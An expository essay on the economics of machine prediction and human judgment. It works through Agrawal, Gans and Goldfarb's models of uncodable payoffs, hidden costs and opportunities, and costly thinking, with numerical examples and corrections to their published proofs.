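# The value of human judgment about payoffs that cannot be written down, as machine prediction improves

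## What do prediction, judgment and an uncodable payoff mean?

Decision theory studies how someone should choose when the result depends on facts they do not yet know. Such a choice requires a forecast of those facts and a judgment of how good or bad each result would be. Machine learning has made forecasts much cheaper and often better, and economists have asked whether this makes judgment more or less valuable. For example, if a machine can estimate how likely a tumour is to be malignant, it could become more or less useful to have someone who knows how much a needless operation would harm the patient.

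Much of this work comes from Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, three economists at the University of Toronto. They use "prediction" for the forecast and "judgment" for the work of finding out what results are worth. Once a payoff is in a program, the machine can make both the forecast and the decision. The hard case for them is an uncodable payoff, one that nobody can describe in advance well enough to put into a rule, a contract or a program.

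### The decision problem

Write x for an action, θ for the state (the uncertain fact on which the result depends) and u(x, θ) for the payoff function, the rule that says what each action is worth in each state. Before choosing, the decision-maker sees a signal s that bears on the state. The textbook instruction is then:

choose x to maximise E[u(x, θ) | s]

For each action, the decision-maker multiplies the payoff in each state by the probability of that state given the signal and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. Prediction affects this choice only through the probabilities. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, define prediction as using information one has to produce information one does not have. This includes forecasting tomorrow's weather, but also finding the right label for a photograph, which does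 not involve the future.

Textbook decision theory takes the payoff u as given. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) say that a person has to work it out for each pairing of an action with a state, which takes time and effort. They call this work judgment, a much narrower meaning than the word has in ordinary speech. A doctor's exceptional skill at recognizing pneumonia, for example, counts as prediction.

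The economist Andrea Prat writes in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* (2019) that almost all economists, computer scientists and decision scientists assume the payoff function is known. He calls this assumption highly unrealistic and considers dropping it an important departure.

### A bank and a university

The 2019 chapter illustrates the point with a bank that has to approve or refuse a card payment. If the bank knew whether the payment was fraudulent, it would only need to know which result was better. It would approve an honest payment and refuse a fraudulent one. When the bank is unsure, it also has to decide how bad each mistake would be.

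Let p be the probability of fraud, L the loss from approving a fraud and C the cost of refusing an honest customer, each measured against the right decision in the same state. Refusing is better when pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C/(C + L). Suppose, for illustration, that an approved fraud costs $200. If refusing an honest customer costs $10, the bank should refuse whenever the probability of fraud is above 10/210, a little under 5%. If it costs $50, the threshold is 50/250, or 20%. So at a 10% chance of fraud, a bank that puts this cost at $10 should refuse and a bank that puts it at $50 should approve, given the same prediction. However much the fraud model improves, the bank still has to determine this cost unless the predictions become certain.

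Prat's example is university admissions. A university can train an algorithm on past applicants and the grades they later earned, and get a fairly accurate forecast of a new applicant's grades. (Prat sets aside the statistical problem that the university sees grades only for applicants it admitted and who then enrolled.) But the university does not know how much a student with high grades is worth to it. That depends on whether its graduates become the inspiring, successful and ethical people who add to its reputation and keep it solvent. Grades are probably related to this, but nobody is sure how. Prat thinks more data analysis will not settle the matter, and that the university needs theory-driven studies of its past, or more qualitative methods.

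In both examples, part of what is called judgment is a forecast. The cost of refusing an honest customer depends partly on how likely she is to take her business elsewhere and how much she would have spent. A bank with good records could predict both with the same sort of machine that scores the fraud. Whether an applicant will become a generous and decent graduate is also a question about the state of the world, though one that takes decades to resolve. Even with these forecasts, someone would still have to decide how to weigh the outcomes, such as how much decency the university should trade for a donation. The line between prediction and judgment therefore depends on how much one includes in the state of the world, and some of what these papers call judgment would become prediction if somebody kept better records.

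### Why a payoff may be missing from the program

People can fail to write down a payoff for quite different reasons, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

The payoff may be *unexamined*, meaning that nobody has thought it through yet. In *Thinking Ahead*, Bolton and Faure-Grimaud (2005) model a decision-maker who starts with a rough belief about an action's payoff and can improve it by a thought-experiment, which may take several periods to yield an answer. Since thinking is slow, she thinks about the pressing decisions and leaves the remote ones until they arise. The idea came from the economist Oliver Hart's remark that people often fail to think carefully about the utility consequences of their own actions. Someone with enough time could work out an unexamined payoff and write it down, and a machine might help. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues propose algorithms as thought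 partners that bring people closer to what they would choose on full reflection.

Or the payoff may be *undescribable*, meaning that people recognise it when they see it but cannot say in advance what they are looking for. Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli (2003), in *Undescribable Events*, start from Justice Potter Stewart of the United States Supreme Court, who said that he might never succeed in defining hard-core pornography, "but I know it when I see it." Their other example is academic tenure. A department could give tenure to anyone with a certain number of papers in top journals. This rule would save a great deal of committee work but get too many cases wrong, and they know of no US research department that has a full written rule.

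The people in this model know the probabilities and the consequences. Their only limitation is that a rule has to be finite, while a full description of a state is an endless list of features, each present or absent. In the extreme case that Al-Najjar and his co-authors construct, no finite description helps to predict the event that matters. If Z is that event and A is any such description, the probability of Z given A is the same as the probability of Z. The difficulty carries over from contracts to machines because a program is also a finite text. Anderlini and Felli (1994), in *Incomplete written contracts*, had already modelled a written contract as an algorithm that takes in a state of the world and returns an outcome.

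To get the extreme case, Al-Najjar and colleagues have to give up countable additivity, a standard assumption that lets one add up the probabilities of infinitely many separate events. They argue that any model with their results must do the same. Under countable additivity, longer descriptions can come as close as one likes to the event, and if payoffs are well behaved, the loss from using a finite rule shrinks to almost nothing. So outside the mathematics, "undescribable" presumably means something weaker, that an adequate rule exists but is far too long for anyone to write.

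Finally, the payoff may be *unverifiable*. Everyone concerned can state the condition and see whether it holds, but they cannot prove it to an outsider such as a court. A machine is in much the same position as the court if its data don't show whether the condition holds, even when the rule can be written in one line.

One decision can involve all of these. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, consider how high the probability of disease should be before a doctor orders a biopsy. The answer depends on the patient's age and medical history, which can be written into a rule, and on the doctor's sense of her personality and preferences, which they say cannot. The patient may never have considered how much she would mind the procedure, in which case time to think would help. Or her preference may be easy to state, such as that she would rather not know, but the hospital's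 records have no field for it. A new question on the admission form would fix that. Or the doctor may pick up something from her manner without being able to say what it is, and neither remedy would do much about that.

### Safe and risky actions

The formal models reduce the decision to two actions. The safe action yields S in every state. The risky action yields either R or r, where R > S > r. Let S be 60, R be 100 and r be 0, with two equally likely states.

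In the 2018 paper, the risky action pays R in the good state and r in the bad one. Suppose the two states are equally likely, R is 100 and r is 0. Without a forecast, the risky action is worth 50 on average, so the person takes the safe action, which pays 60. If a machine reveals the true state with probability e, the person can collect 100 instead of 60 whenever it reveals the good state, which raises the expected payoff to 60 + 20e. The person in this version already has a usable estimate of each payoff, and judgment corrects it. Thinking about the case may uncover an undescribed feature that makes the risky action better than expected (a hidden opportunity) or worse (a hidden cost).

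The 2019 chapter uses the same letters differently. There nobody knows at the outset what the risky action pays in either state. In each state, independently, it pays R with some probability v and r otherwise; let v be one half. This is uncertainty about the payoff given the state, and learning the state does nothing to remove it. Four cases show how the inputs combine:

- With neither prediction nor judgment, the risky action is worth 50 on average, so the person takes the safe 60.
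- With perfect prediction alone, she knows which state holds but not what the risky action pays there. It is still worth 50 on average, and she still takes 60.
- With free and complete judgment alone, she knows what the risky action pays in each state but not which state holds. She takes the risk only if it pays 100 in both, which happens a quarter of the time. Her expected payoff is 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 60 = 70.
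- With both, she knows what the risky action pays in the state that holds. Half the time that is 100, and otherwise she takes 60, for an average of 80.

Prediction adds nothing to the expected payoff without judgment and adds 10 with it. The difference between those two gains, +10, is the cross-effect. Two inputs are complements when the cross-effect is positive, so that more of one raises the return to the other, and substitutes when it is negative. For small improvements, the cross-effect is the mixed second derivative of the expected payoff with respect to the quality of prediction and the quality of judgment. The list above compares no judgment with perfect judgment, but a slight improvement to judgment that is already good can have a negative cross-effect.

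The payoffs in the 2019 chapter, which adapts Bolton and Faure-Grimaud's model, are unexamined. The person thinks about them, has some probability of finding the answer in a given period, and knows it once she finds it. Agrawal and colleagues accept that someone could then encode the answer in a machine. Their 2018 paper calls some factors "indescribable" and mentions intuition and drawing analogies. But its algebra contains only the probability that the person notices a hidden feature when there is one, and a feature that nobody had yet considered would give the same equations. Indescribability is not in the equations, but it explains why a person notices the feature and the machine doesn't. Neither basic model needs unverifiable payoffs, because each has a single decision-maker with nobody to convince. Prat comes closer to unverifiable payoffs when he asks how to reward a university's leaders,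 since an outsider can check the grades of the students they admit far more easily than their effect on the university's long-term reputation.

### Judgment as whatever is left over

Agrawal and colleagues (2018) define judgment negatively, as an intervention that nobody can describe. They think they have to, because a machine might absorb any intervention that somebody could describe. They concede that the definition is useful only in a static setting, since the boundary between judgment and prediction can move as machines learn. Suppose a loan officer sees a hidden cost and turns down an application that the machine favoured. Her refusal becomes data. After enough refusals, the machine may infer when such costs arise, and spotting them then counts as prediction rather than judgment.

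On this definition, the claim that judgment stays with people is close to true by construction. Any task that a machine takes over no longer counts as judgment, so no amount of automation could count against the claim. To test it, one would have to list specific decisions in advance and see who makes them later.

The 2018 paper also treats "described" and "coded" as the same thing, and they are not. The 2019 chapter contains a counterexample. People are good at recognising familiar faces and would struggle to explain how they do it, yet machine learning manages the task by connecting names to patterns in images. Nobody had to describe the skill. Recognising a face is a matter of the state and not of the payoff, so this does not show that machines can judge. It does show that knowing a thing only when one sees it is no barrier in itself, provided that someone can collect enough examples. And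 if undescribable usually means that the rule would be too long to write, then a trained network, which is in effect a very long rule that nobody wrote, might be able to hold it. (Whether systems that train on human choices really pick up what people value is a further question.)

The 2019 chapter avoids most of this by defining judgment as the work of finding u, whoever or whatever does it. The chapter separately assumes that only humans can do this work, on the ground that AI had no way to infer a human being's utility function, beyond rudimentary experiments in closed environments. Agrawal still held a version of this view in August 2025, when he told an interviewer that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs (Euchner and Agrawal (2025), in *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*). Stated that way, the view is a claim about what machines can do, and evidence could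 show it to be false.

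## Does better prediction make judgment more or less valuable?

In the four cases above, prediction and judgment look like complements, because prediction was worth nothing without judgment and 10 with it. In the 2018 paper by Agrawal and colleagues, judgment corrects an estimate that the person already has, and the effect of better prediction depends on the direction of the correction. As prediction improves, it becomes less valuable to notice that the risky action is better than it looks, and more valuable to notice that it is worse.

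### Hidden opportunities and hidden costs

As before, the two states are equally likely, the risky action yields R in the good state and r in the bad one, and a machine reveals the state with probability e. A hidden opportunity, present with probability ρ/2, raises the good-state payoff from R to R + Δ. A hidden cost, equally likely, lowers it to R − Δ. The two never occur together, and neither affects r. Their effects cancel on average, so someone who can't spot them still expects R in the good state. When there is an opportunity, the person spots it with probability λ_G (G for good news), and when there is a cost, she spots it with probability λ_B.

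Agrawal and his co-authors choose the payoffs so that each kind of information can change the decision:

- (R + r)/2 < S, so that with no information she takes the safe action.
- (R + Δ + r)/2 > S, so that a known opportunity makes the risky action worth taking even when she doesn't know the state.
- R − Δ < S, so that a known cost makes the safe action better even when the state is certainly good.

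If R = 10, S = 6, r = 0, Δ = 5 and ρ = 0.4, a fifth of cases contain an opportunity and another fifth contain a cost.

Suppose the machine reveals nothing. The person plans to take the safe 6, since the risky action is worth only 5 on average. If she spots a hidden cost, she has one more reason to do what she was going to do anyway. If she spots an opportunity, the risky action pays 15 or 0 with equal chances, which is worth 7.5, so she switches and gains 1.5 on average. Opportunities arise in a fifth of cases, so the ability to spot every one of them is worth 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30 per decision. (It also makes her results more variable, because half of those gambles end with nothing.)

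Now suppose the machine reveals the state. Half the time the state is bad, so she takes the safe action, and no hidden feature matters because none of them affects r. The other half of the time the state is good, and she plans to take the risky action for a payoff of 10. A hidden opportunity would raise that payoff to 15, but spotting it wouldn't change her choice. A hidden cost would lower it to 5, so if she spots one she switches to the safe action, which yields 6, and gains 1. This happens in a tenth of all cases, so the ability to spot every cost is worth 0.10.

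The machine reveals the state with probability e, so the return to λ_G is 0.30(1 − e) and the return to λ_B is 0.10e. In general:

return to λ_G = (1 − e) × (ρ/2) × [(R + Δ + r)/2 − S]

return to λ_B = e × (ρ/4) × [S − (R − Δ)]

The second and third assumptions make both square brackets positive. Raising e therefore lowers the first return and raises the second, which is all the proof requires. In terms of the cross-effect, prediction is a substitute for judgment about hidden opportunities and a complement to judgment about hidden costs. (The published proof has ρ/2 where the second formula has ρ/4. The paper's own payoff equation gives ρ/4, and the slip does not affect the sign.)

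### Why only some news matters

Judgment is valuable only when it changes the decision, and a forecast can change what the person would choose without judgment. With no forecast, she would choose the safe action, so judgment matters only if it shows that the risky action is better. A favorable forecast makes the risky action her default, and judgment then matters only if it shows that the safe one is better.

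In slides for a 2018 workshop, Agrawal and colleagues use radiology as an example. The safe action is an invasive procedure to identify a mass. The risky action is to wait and see whether more symptoms develop. Better readings of scans let doctors wait more often, so patients undergo fewer invasive procedures. The valuable judgment is then noticing a reason not to wait, such as that a patient would find months of uncertainty unbearable.

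They add that judgment will also be valuable where the machine recommends the invasive procedure and a doctor chooses to wait. This does not follow from the model. After a bad forecast, waiting, which is the risky action, yields r whatever the doctor notices, so she never has a reason to wait. She would have one only if a hidden feature could make waiting attractive in the bad state too, or if bad forecasts were wrong rather often. In the example, she would need to know of an opportunity, and the bad forecast would need to have more than a 40% chance of being wrong.

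Agrawal and colleagues relate their result to a finding about investment that the economist Yishay Maoz and others call the "bad news principle". Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) considers an investor who can start a project now or wait for more information, but cannot undo it once she starts. She should invest now only if what she would lose by waiting, such as output, exceeds the probability that the coming news will show the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake.

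Suppose an investor can build a factory now or wait a year, at a cost of 1, to learn whether it would lose money. The chance of bad news is 20%. If the factory would lose 4 in that case, waiting avoids an expected loss of 0.8, which is less than the cost of waiting, so she should build now. If it would lose 6, waiting avoids an expected loss of 1.2, so she should wait. The profit after good news doesn't affect the choice, because she would build in that case either way. A project with a large expected profit can therefore be worth postponing while a barely profitable one is worth starting today.

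The connection to Bernanke's investor is an analogy, because the person in the judgment model can't postpone her decision and doesn't face an irreversible one. In both cases, information has value only if it could make someone abandon her plan. Bernanke's investor plans to invest, so the news that matters is bad news. The person in the judgment model would play safe without a machine, so what matters to her is good news about the risky option.

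### People who notice both

Someone who is good at spotting hidden costs can probably spot some hidden opportunities too. If one ability covers both, so that λ_G = λ_B, its return is the sum of the two separate returns. In the example this is 0.30(1 − e) + 0.10e, or 0.30 − 0.20e, which falls as prediction improves.

Other payoffs give the opposite result. If S = 8 and Δ = 7, with R = 10, r = 0 and ρ = 0.4 unchanged, a known opportunity makes the uninformed gamble worth 8.5, only 0.5 more than the safe action. A known cost in the good state reduces the gamble's payoff to 3, compared with 8 from the safe action. The return to λ_G is 0.10(1 − e) and the return to λ_B is 0.50e, so the value of general judgment is 0.10 + 0.40e, which rises with e.

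| Return to judgment about | e = 0 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities (S = 6, Δ = 5) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Costs (S = 6, Δ = 5) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Both (S = 6, Δ = 5) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Opportunities (S = 8, Δ = 7) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Costs (S = 8, Δ = 7) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both (S = 8, Δ = 7) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Adding the two cross-effects gives (ρ/4)(3S − 2R − r). So general judgment and prediction are complements when

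S − r > 2(R − S)

The left side is what the person loses, compared with playing safe, by taking the risk in the bad state. The right side is twice what she gains by taking it in the good state. In the first example the two sides are 6 and 8, and in the second they are 8 and 4. Neither ρ nor Δ appears on either side, because ρ scales both cross-effects equally and a larger Δ adds as much to the value of spotting opportunities without a forecast as to the value of spotting costs with one.

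The condition is easier to interpret as a probability. With no hidden features, the risky action is worth taking when the chance of the good state exceeds (S − r)/(R − r), and the condition holds when this threshold is above two-thirds. The threshold is 60% in the first example and 80% in the second. The model already requires it to be above one half, since otherwise she would take the risk without a forecast. So better prediction makes general judgment more valuable when the risky action needs fairly strong evidence in its favour, and less valuable when the action was nearly worth taking without any evidence.

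### When people already take the risk

The result about hidden costs depends on the first assumption, that people take the safe action when they have no forecast. If S = 4, R = 10, r = 0, Δ = 7 and ρ = 0.4, the risky action is worth 5 without a forecast, so the person now takes it. If she spots a hidden cost, the risky action is worth only 1.5 and switching to the safe action gains her 2.5, which makes the ability to spot hidden costs worth 0.50 without a machine. When the machine always reveals the state, she already avoids the risky action in the bad state. Spotting a cost then gains her only 1 in the good state, where she gets 4 instead of 3, and the ability is worth 0.10. Judgment about hidden costs is therefore a substitute for prediction in this case. Judgment about hidden opportunities is worth nothing at any e, because she never passes up the risky action in the good state.

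This reversal doesn't require equally likely states. If p is the probability of the good state and she takes the risk by default, spotting a hidden cost saves her (1 − p)(S − r) more when she has no forecast than when she has a perfect one. Most card payments, for example, are honest, so a bank with no fraud model would presumably approve nearly all of them, and an employee who can spot troublesome cases would be more useful there than at a bank with a model. Better prediction makes judgment about hidden costs more valuable when it leads people to take risks they used to decline, but less valuable when they were already taking those risks, because it prevents some of the losses that judgment would have prevented.

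### More predictions or more reliable ones

So far the machine has either given no forecast or given a correct one. Agrawal and colleagues also consider a machine whose good forecasts are correct only with probability a, which is still high enough for the person to act on them. They then suppose that a designer can raise e only by lowering a, because a machine that gives forecasts more often will be wrong more often. They also interpret e as the chance that a person understands the forecast, in which case the trade-off is that forecasts that are easier to explain are less reliable.

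They conclude that better judgment about hidden costs should lead the designer to choose more frequent and less reliable forecasts. Their proof requires R − r ≤ Δ, which means that a hidden cost makes the risky action pay no more in the good state than in the bad one. Neither of the main examples above meets this condition, but the result does not need it. What matters to the designer is the marginal value of frequency divided by the marginal value of reliability. The paper's payoff formula makes this ratio

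(1/e) × [a − (S − r + g)/(R − r + λ_B k)]

where k = (ρ/2)(S + Δ − R) and g = λ_G(ρ/2)(R + Δ + r − 2S). The assumptions make k positive and keep g from being negative. A higher λ_B therefore increases the denominator of the fraction and raises the ratio, which favours frequency whatever the size of Δ. A higher λ_G increases g and favours reliability.

The payoff formula is flawed because it assigns a person r whenever a good forecast turns out to be wrong, even if she had spotted a hidden cost and retreated to S. It therefore leaves out the protection that Agrawal and colleagues use to explain their result, which is that a person who spots a hidden cost takes the safe action and so avoids the risk of an unreliable forecast. Correcting the formula adds this protection to the model and leaves the direction of the result unchanged, again without the condition on Δ. In the first example, a good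 forecast with 80% reliability makes the risky action worth 8. A known cost reduces that to 4, so the person gains 2 by playing safe, compared with 1 if the forecast were certain.

The correction also limits what "better prediction" can mean in the original result. If the machine always gives a forecast, raising its reliability from 80% to 100% halves the return to spotting hidden costs, from 0.20 to 0.10. This is because retreating when she spots a hidden cost no longer also protects her from falsely favorable forecasts. The return falls with reliability whenever R − Δ exceeds r, as it does in both main examples. So judgment about hidden costs complements more frequent prediction but can substitute for more reliable prediction.

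In the first example, the designer might choose between two machines for someone who never spots opportunities. One gives a forecast 90% of the time and is right 80% of the time. The other gives a forecast half the time and is always right. If the person never spots hidden costs either, the expected payoff is 6.90 with the frequent machine and 7.00 with the reliable one. If she spots every hidden cost, the expected payoffs are 7.08 and 7.05, so the frequent machine is better.

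### The opposite result in the companion paper

In *Prediction, Judgment and Uncertainty*, an early draft of the 2019 chapter, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017) find that better judgment makes accuracy matter more than frequency. The result already appears in the abstract of their July 2017 draft, which has the same title as their 2018 paper. Their January 2018 version of the chapter still states the result in the introduction and conclusion, but omits the section that contained the proof. The published chapter goes directly from complements and substitutes to complexity.

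As in the published chapter, the person has to work out the risky payoffs by thinking, which takes time. Here, a round of thought multiplies the eventual payoff by a factor q between 0 and 1, and better judgment means a q closer to 1. As before, R = 100, S = 60, r = 0, the states are equally likely, and the risky action pays 100 in any given state with probability v = 1/2.

If a forecast arrives, she considers what the risky action would pay in the predicted state. Half the time she finds that it pays 100 and takes it; otherwise she takes 60. With a perfectly reliable forecast, this is worth 80q. If the forecast is right only 80% of the time, the risky action she takes is worth 90 rather than 100, because it pays 50 on average in the other state, and the total falls to 75q.

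If no forecast arrives, she can take 60 without thinking. She can also think about one state and take the risk if it pays 100 there, which is worth 67.5q. Or, if the risk pays 100 in the first state, she can think about the second too and take the risk only if it pays 100 in both. This last option is worth 30q + 40q², where q is squared because the second round of thinking adds another delay. Taking 60 at once is best when q is below about 0.89, thinking about one state is best from there to about 0.94, and thinking about both is best above that.

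Here are the expected payoffs from the same two machines:

| q | Payoff with no forecast | Frequent machine (90% of the time, 80% right) | Reliable machine (50% of the time, always right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 60.0 | 63.4 | 64.0 |
| 0.90 | 60.8 | 66.8 | 66.4 |
| 0.95 | 64.6 | 70.6 | 70.3 |
| 1.00 | 70.0 | 74.5 | 75.0 |

As the quality of judgment, q, improves, the best choice shifts from the machine with more reliable forecasts to the one that forecasts more often, and then back again. When q is low, the person thinks only if she has a forecast, so better judgment raises her payoff only when a forecast arrives, which makes frequent forecasts more valuable to her. In the middle range, every payoff is proportional to q, so improving it cannot change the ranking of the machines. When q is high, she may think twice without a forecast but only once with one. Better judgment then helps most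 when there is no forecast, so missing forecasts matter less and reliability matters relatively more.

The algebra gives the same pattern. Let M = vR + (1 − v)r be the average payoff of the risky action in a state she hasn't thought about, and let A = v[aR + (1 − a)M] + (1 − v)S. When she takes the safe action without a forecast, the marginal value of frequency divided by that of reliability is

(A − S/q) / [e v (R − M)]

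which rises with q. When she is willing to think about both states, it is

{aR + (1 − a)M − q[vR + (1 − v)S]} / [e(R − M)]

which falls with q. Agrawal and colleagues derive the second expression and show that q drops out in the middle range. They pass over the range in which she takes the safe action without thinking, where their result reverses. Their general statement, that better judgment lowers the best frequency and raises the best accuracy, therefore holds only for people whose judgment is already good.

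The two papers disagree because they make different assumptions about what a person can do without a forecast. In the 2018 model, skill at spotting hidden costs is useless without a forecast, so improving it makes forecasts more desirable. In the companion model, a good thinker can work through both states unaided, so improving her judgment makes her less dependent on the machine. Skill at spotting hidden opportunities has the same effect in the 2018 model, because it is useful only when there is no forecast. A hospital choosing between the two machines would therefore need to know what its doctors do when a scan comes back without a reading. If they send every such patient for the invasive procedure, better judgment about hidden costs strengthens the case for the machine that gives more readings. If they can already weigh both possibilities well, further improvement in their judgment strengthens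 the case for the machine that gives fewer readings and makes fewer mistakes.

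## What changes when judgment takes time?

The companion model used a factor q for what a person gives up by stopping to think. In the published chapter, Agrawal and colleagues derive q from how quickly she thinks and how much she loses by waiting, then work out when thinking is worth the delay. A forecast can raise or lower the value of a judgment, as in the model of hidden opportunities and hidden costs, but here it can also determine whether anyone makes the judgment at all.

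### The cost of a thought

Suppose a person is thinking about what the risky action would pay in one particular state. In each period she finds the answer with probability λ. If she fails, she can try again in the next period, but a payoff that arrives one period later is worth only δ times as much to her. She may succeed at once, after one period's delay, after two, and so on. Thinking until she finds the answer therefore multiplies the payoff she goes on to collect by

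λ̂ = λ + (1 − λ)δλ + (1 − λ)²δ²λ + … = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ)

If she has a 50% chance of success in each period and δ is 0.9, then λ̂ is 0.91, so the time she spends thinking reduces the value of the payoff by 9%. A failed attempt leaves her in the same position as before, so if thinking was worth starting, it is worth continuing until she succeeds.

λ̂, which Agrawal and colleagues treat as the quality of judgment, also depends on patience. To reach a λ̂ of 0.97, someone who loses 10% of the payoff by waiting a period needs a 76% chance of success per period, while someone who loses only 1% needs a 24% chance. Judgment can therefore count as "easy" in this model even when the question is hard, if waiting loses little of the payoff.

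### A worked case

A woman has to decide whether to take a job abroad. The state is whether the job will become permanent, which has a probability of 55%. Staying at home is worth 6 to her either way. She hasn't yet thought about what moving would be worth. As far as she knows, moving is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0 if the job becomes permanent, and the same is true if it turns out to be temporary. The values in the two states are independent. In the notation used so far, R = 10, S = 6, r = 0 and v = 0.5.

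If she doesn't think, moving is worth 5 on average and she stays. A forecast alone again adds nothing, but only because she expects the same payoff from moving in both states. In the July 2017 draft by Agrawal and colleagues, these expectations can differ. If she believed that moving had a 70% chance of being worth 10 in the permanent state and a 30% chance in the temporary one, a forecast of permanence would make moving worth 7, and she would move without thinking further. The forecast would then be worth 0.55 on average. People usually have some idea of how their payoffs differ between states before they think hard, so the claim that prediction is worthless without judgment is probably too strong for most real decisions.

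With a forecast, she only has to think about the state that will arise. Half the time she finds that moving is worth 10, and otherwise she stays and gets 6, so her expected payoff is 8λ̂. This is better than staying without thinking if λ̂ is above 0.75.

Without a forecast, she should begin with the likelier state. If she finds that moving would be worth 0 there, she can stop thinking and stay at home. Even if moving were worth 10 in the other state, it would be worth only 4.5 overall. If she finds that it would be worth 10 in the permanent state, it is worth 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 5 = 7.75 overall, and she has two options:

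- She can move at once. Her expected payoff from this plan is λ̂(0.5 × 7.75 + 0.5 × 6) = 6.875λ̂, which is above 6 when λ̂ exceeds 0.873.
- She can also think about the temporary state, and move only if moving is worth 10 there too. This raises the payoff from 7.75 to 8 but costs another round of thought, so it is worthwhile only if 8λ̂ > 7.75, or λ̂ > 0.969. The whole plan is worth 3λ̂ + 4λ̂².

| λ̂ | What she thinks about without a forecast | Payoff without a forecast | Payoff with a forecast | Value of the forecast |
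|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Nothing | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0 |
| 0.80 | Nothing | 6.00 | 6.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | The likelier state | 6.19 | 7.20 | 1.01 |
| 0.97 | The likelier state, then perhaps the other | 6.67 | 7.76 | 1.09 |
| 1.00 | The likelier state, then perhaps the other | 7.00 | 8.00 | 1.00 |

For the general thresholds, let μ be the probability of the likelier state. Let B = vR + (1 − v)S, her expected payoff when she knows the state and has judged it. Let G = μR + (1 − μ)[vR + (1 − v)r], the value of the risky action once she knows that it pays R in the likelier state. With a forecast, she thinks if λ̂ > S/B. Without a forecast, she thinks about the likelier state if λ̂ > S/[vG + (1 − v)S], and after good news she goes on to the other state if λ̂ > G/B. When G is below S, good news about one state is not enough to justify the risk, so she either thinks about neither state or is prepared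 to think about both.

### What the forecast saves

The forecast is valuable partly because it saves her from thinking about a state that won't arise. Suppose λ̂ is 0.9. If she has to think through both states before the forecast arrives, her payoff is 0.9² × 8 = 6.48. If the forecast comes first, she thinks through only one state, and her payoff is 0.9 × 8 = 7.20.

The rest of the forecast's value comes from being able to act differently in different states, which is why the forecast is still worth 1 when λ̂ is 1 and thinking involves no loss. Suppose someone has found that moving is worth 10 if the job is permanent and 0 if it is temporary. A forecast lets her move if the job is permanent and stay if it is temporary, instead of making one choice for both cases.

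In the original model by Bolton and Faure-Grimaud, the decision-maker can also avoid wasted thought by postponing it. She pays an amount I to start a project, learns the state one period later, and then chooses between the safe and the risky action. She can think before she invests or after she learns the state. If she waits, she has only one state to think about, but she has already invested, and every further period of thought delays her return.

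Suppose the risky action pays 10 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, the safe one pays 6, the two states are equally likely, and λ̂ and δ are both 0.9. If the project costs 2, investing first is worth 5.13 and planning for both states first is worth 4.80. If it costs 5, investing first is worth 2.13 and planning for both states first is worth 2.37. Planning first delays the project, which loses more profit when the project is cheap, but it also shortens the wait between paying for the project and earning the return, which matters more when the project is expensive. When the cost is between about 3.4 and 4.5, her best option is to plan for one state, invest if the news is good, and plan for the other state if it is bad.

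Bolton and Faure-Grimaud also find that if the states differ only in likelihood, ease or payoff, and in just one of these, she should think first about the likelier, easier or higher-payoff state. When there are too many states, she should not plan at all. For the project that costs 5, fourteen equally likely states are already too many.

The woman with the job offer can't put off thinking until she learns the state, because she has to choose before then. A forecast lets her wait until she knows which state matters, as Bolton and Faure-Grimaud's investor can by investing first. She could avoid the same thinking without a machine if her employer let her start the job and decide about moving once she knew whether it was permanent. So part of a forecast's value in this model depends on people having to commit early.

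### Judgment can be too hard or too easy

In the abstract of their January 2018 version, Agrawal and colleagues write that prediction and judgment are complements "as long as judgment is not too difficult." They repeat this condition in the introduction and conclusion of the published chapter. But in the proposition they prove, the limit is at the easy end. Prediction and judgment are complements when λ̂ is below the level at which the decision-maker would think about a second state without a forecast, and substitutes above that level, where judgment is very easy.

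Both limits are real. To see this in the worked case, compare what she gains when λ̂ rises by 0.01:

- Below 0.75, she gains nothing with or without a forecast, because she never thinks. The cross-effect is zero, although the proposition counts this range as complementary.
- Between 0.75 and 0.873, she gains 0.08 with a forecast and nothing without one, since only a forecast makes thinking worthwhile.
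- Between 0.873 and 0.969, she gains 0.08 with a forecast and about 0.07 without one.
- Above 0.969, she gains 0.08 with a forecast and about 0.11 without one, because she may now have to think twice when there is no forecast. Better judgment makes the forecast less valuable.

So prediction and judgment are complements between 0.75 and 0.969 and substitutes above that. (The published proof contains a slip. One step relies on S(S − 2R) being positive, which is impossible when R is larger than S. The correct expression is 2S(2S − R), which is positive under the chapter's assumptions if r is not negative, and the conclusion stands.)

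The July 2017 draft had another condition, that the two inputs are complements if the expected payoffs in the two states, before any thought, are not too different. This does not hold in the published model, because the expected payoffs in the worked case are identical and the inputs still become substitutes when λ̂ is high enough.

The substitution is rather weak. The value of the forecast rises from zero to 1.09 as λ̂ rises to 0.969, then falls to 1.00 as λ̂ reaches 1. Substitution also requires real uncertainty about the state. If the two states are equally likely, it begins at a λ̂ of 0.94. If one state has a probability of 60% or more, good news about that state is enough to justify moving, so she never thinks about the other and the inputs are never substitutes.

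### Other defaults and other costs

The hidden-cost result reversed when people took the risk by default. Agrawal and colleagues say that the default makes no qualitative difference in the model where thinking takes time, and an example supports this claim. If staying at home is worth 4 instead of 6, her default is to move when she has neither a forecast nor time to think. Prediction and judgment are then complements for λ̂ between 0.71 and 0.94, and substitutes above that.

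The default does affect how she uses what she learns. When staying is worth 6, bad news about the first state ends her thinking, because nothing she could learn about the other state would make her move. When staying is worth 4, good news ends it, because moving is then better whatever she learns about the other state. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud's investor also stops after good news, but for a different reason: she is going to invest in any case, and good news makes her more eager to start collecting the return. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud offer this as an explanation of satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for a good enough option instead of searching for the best.

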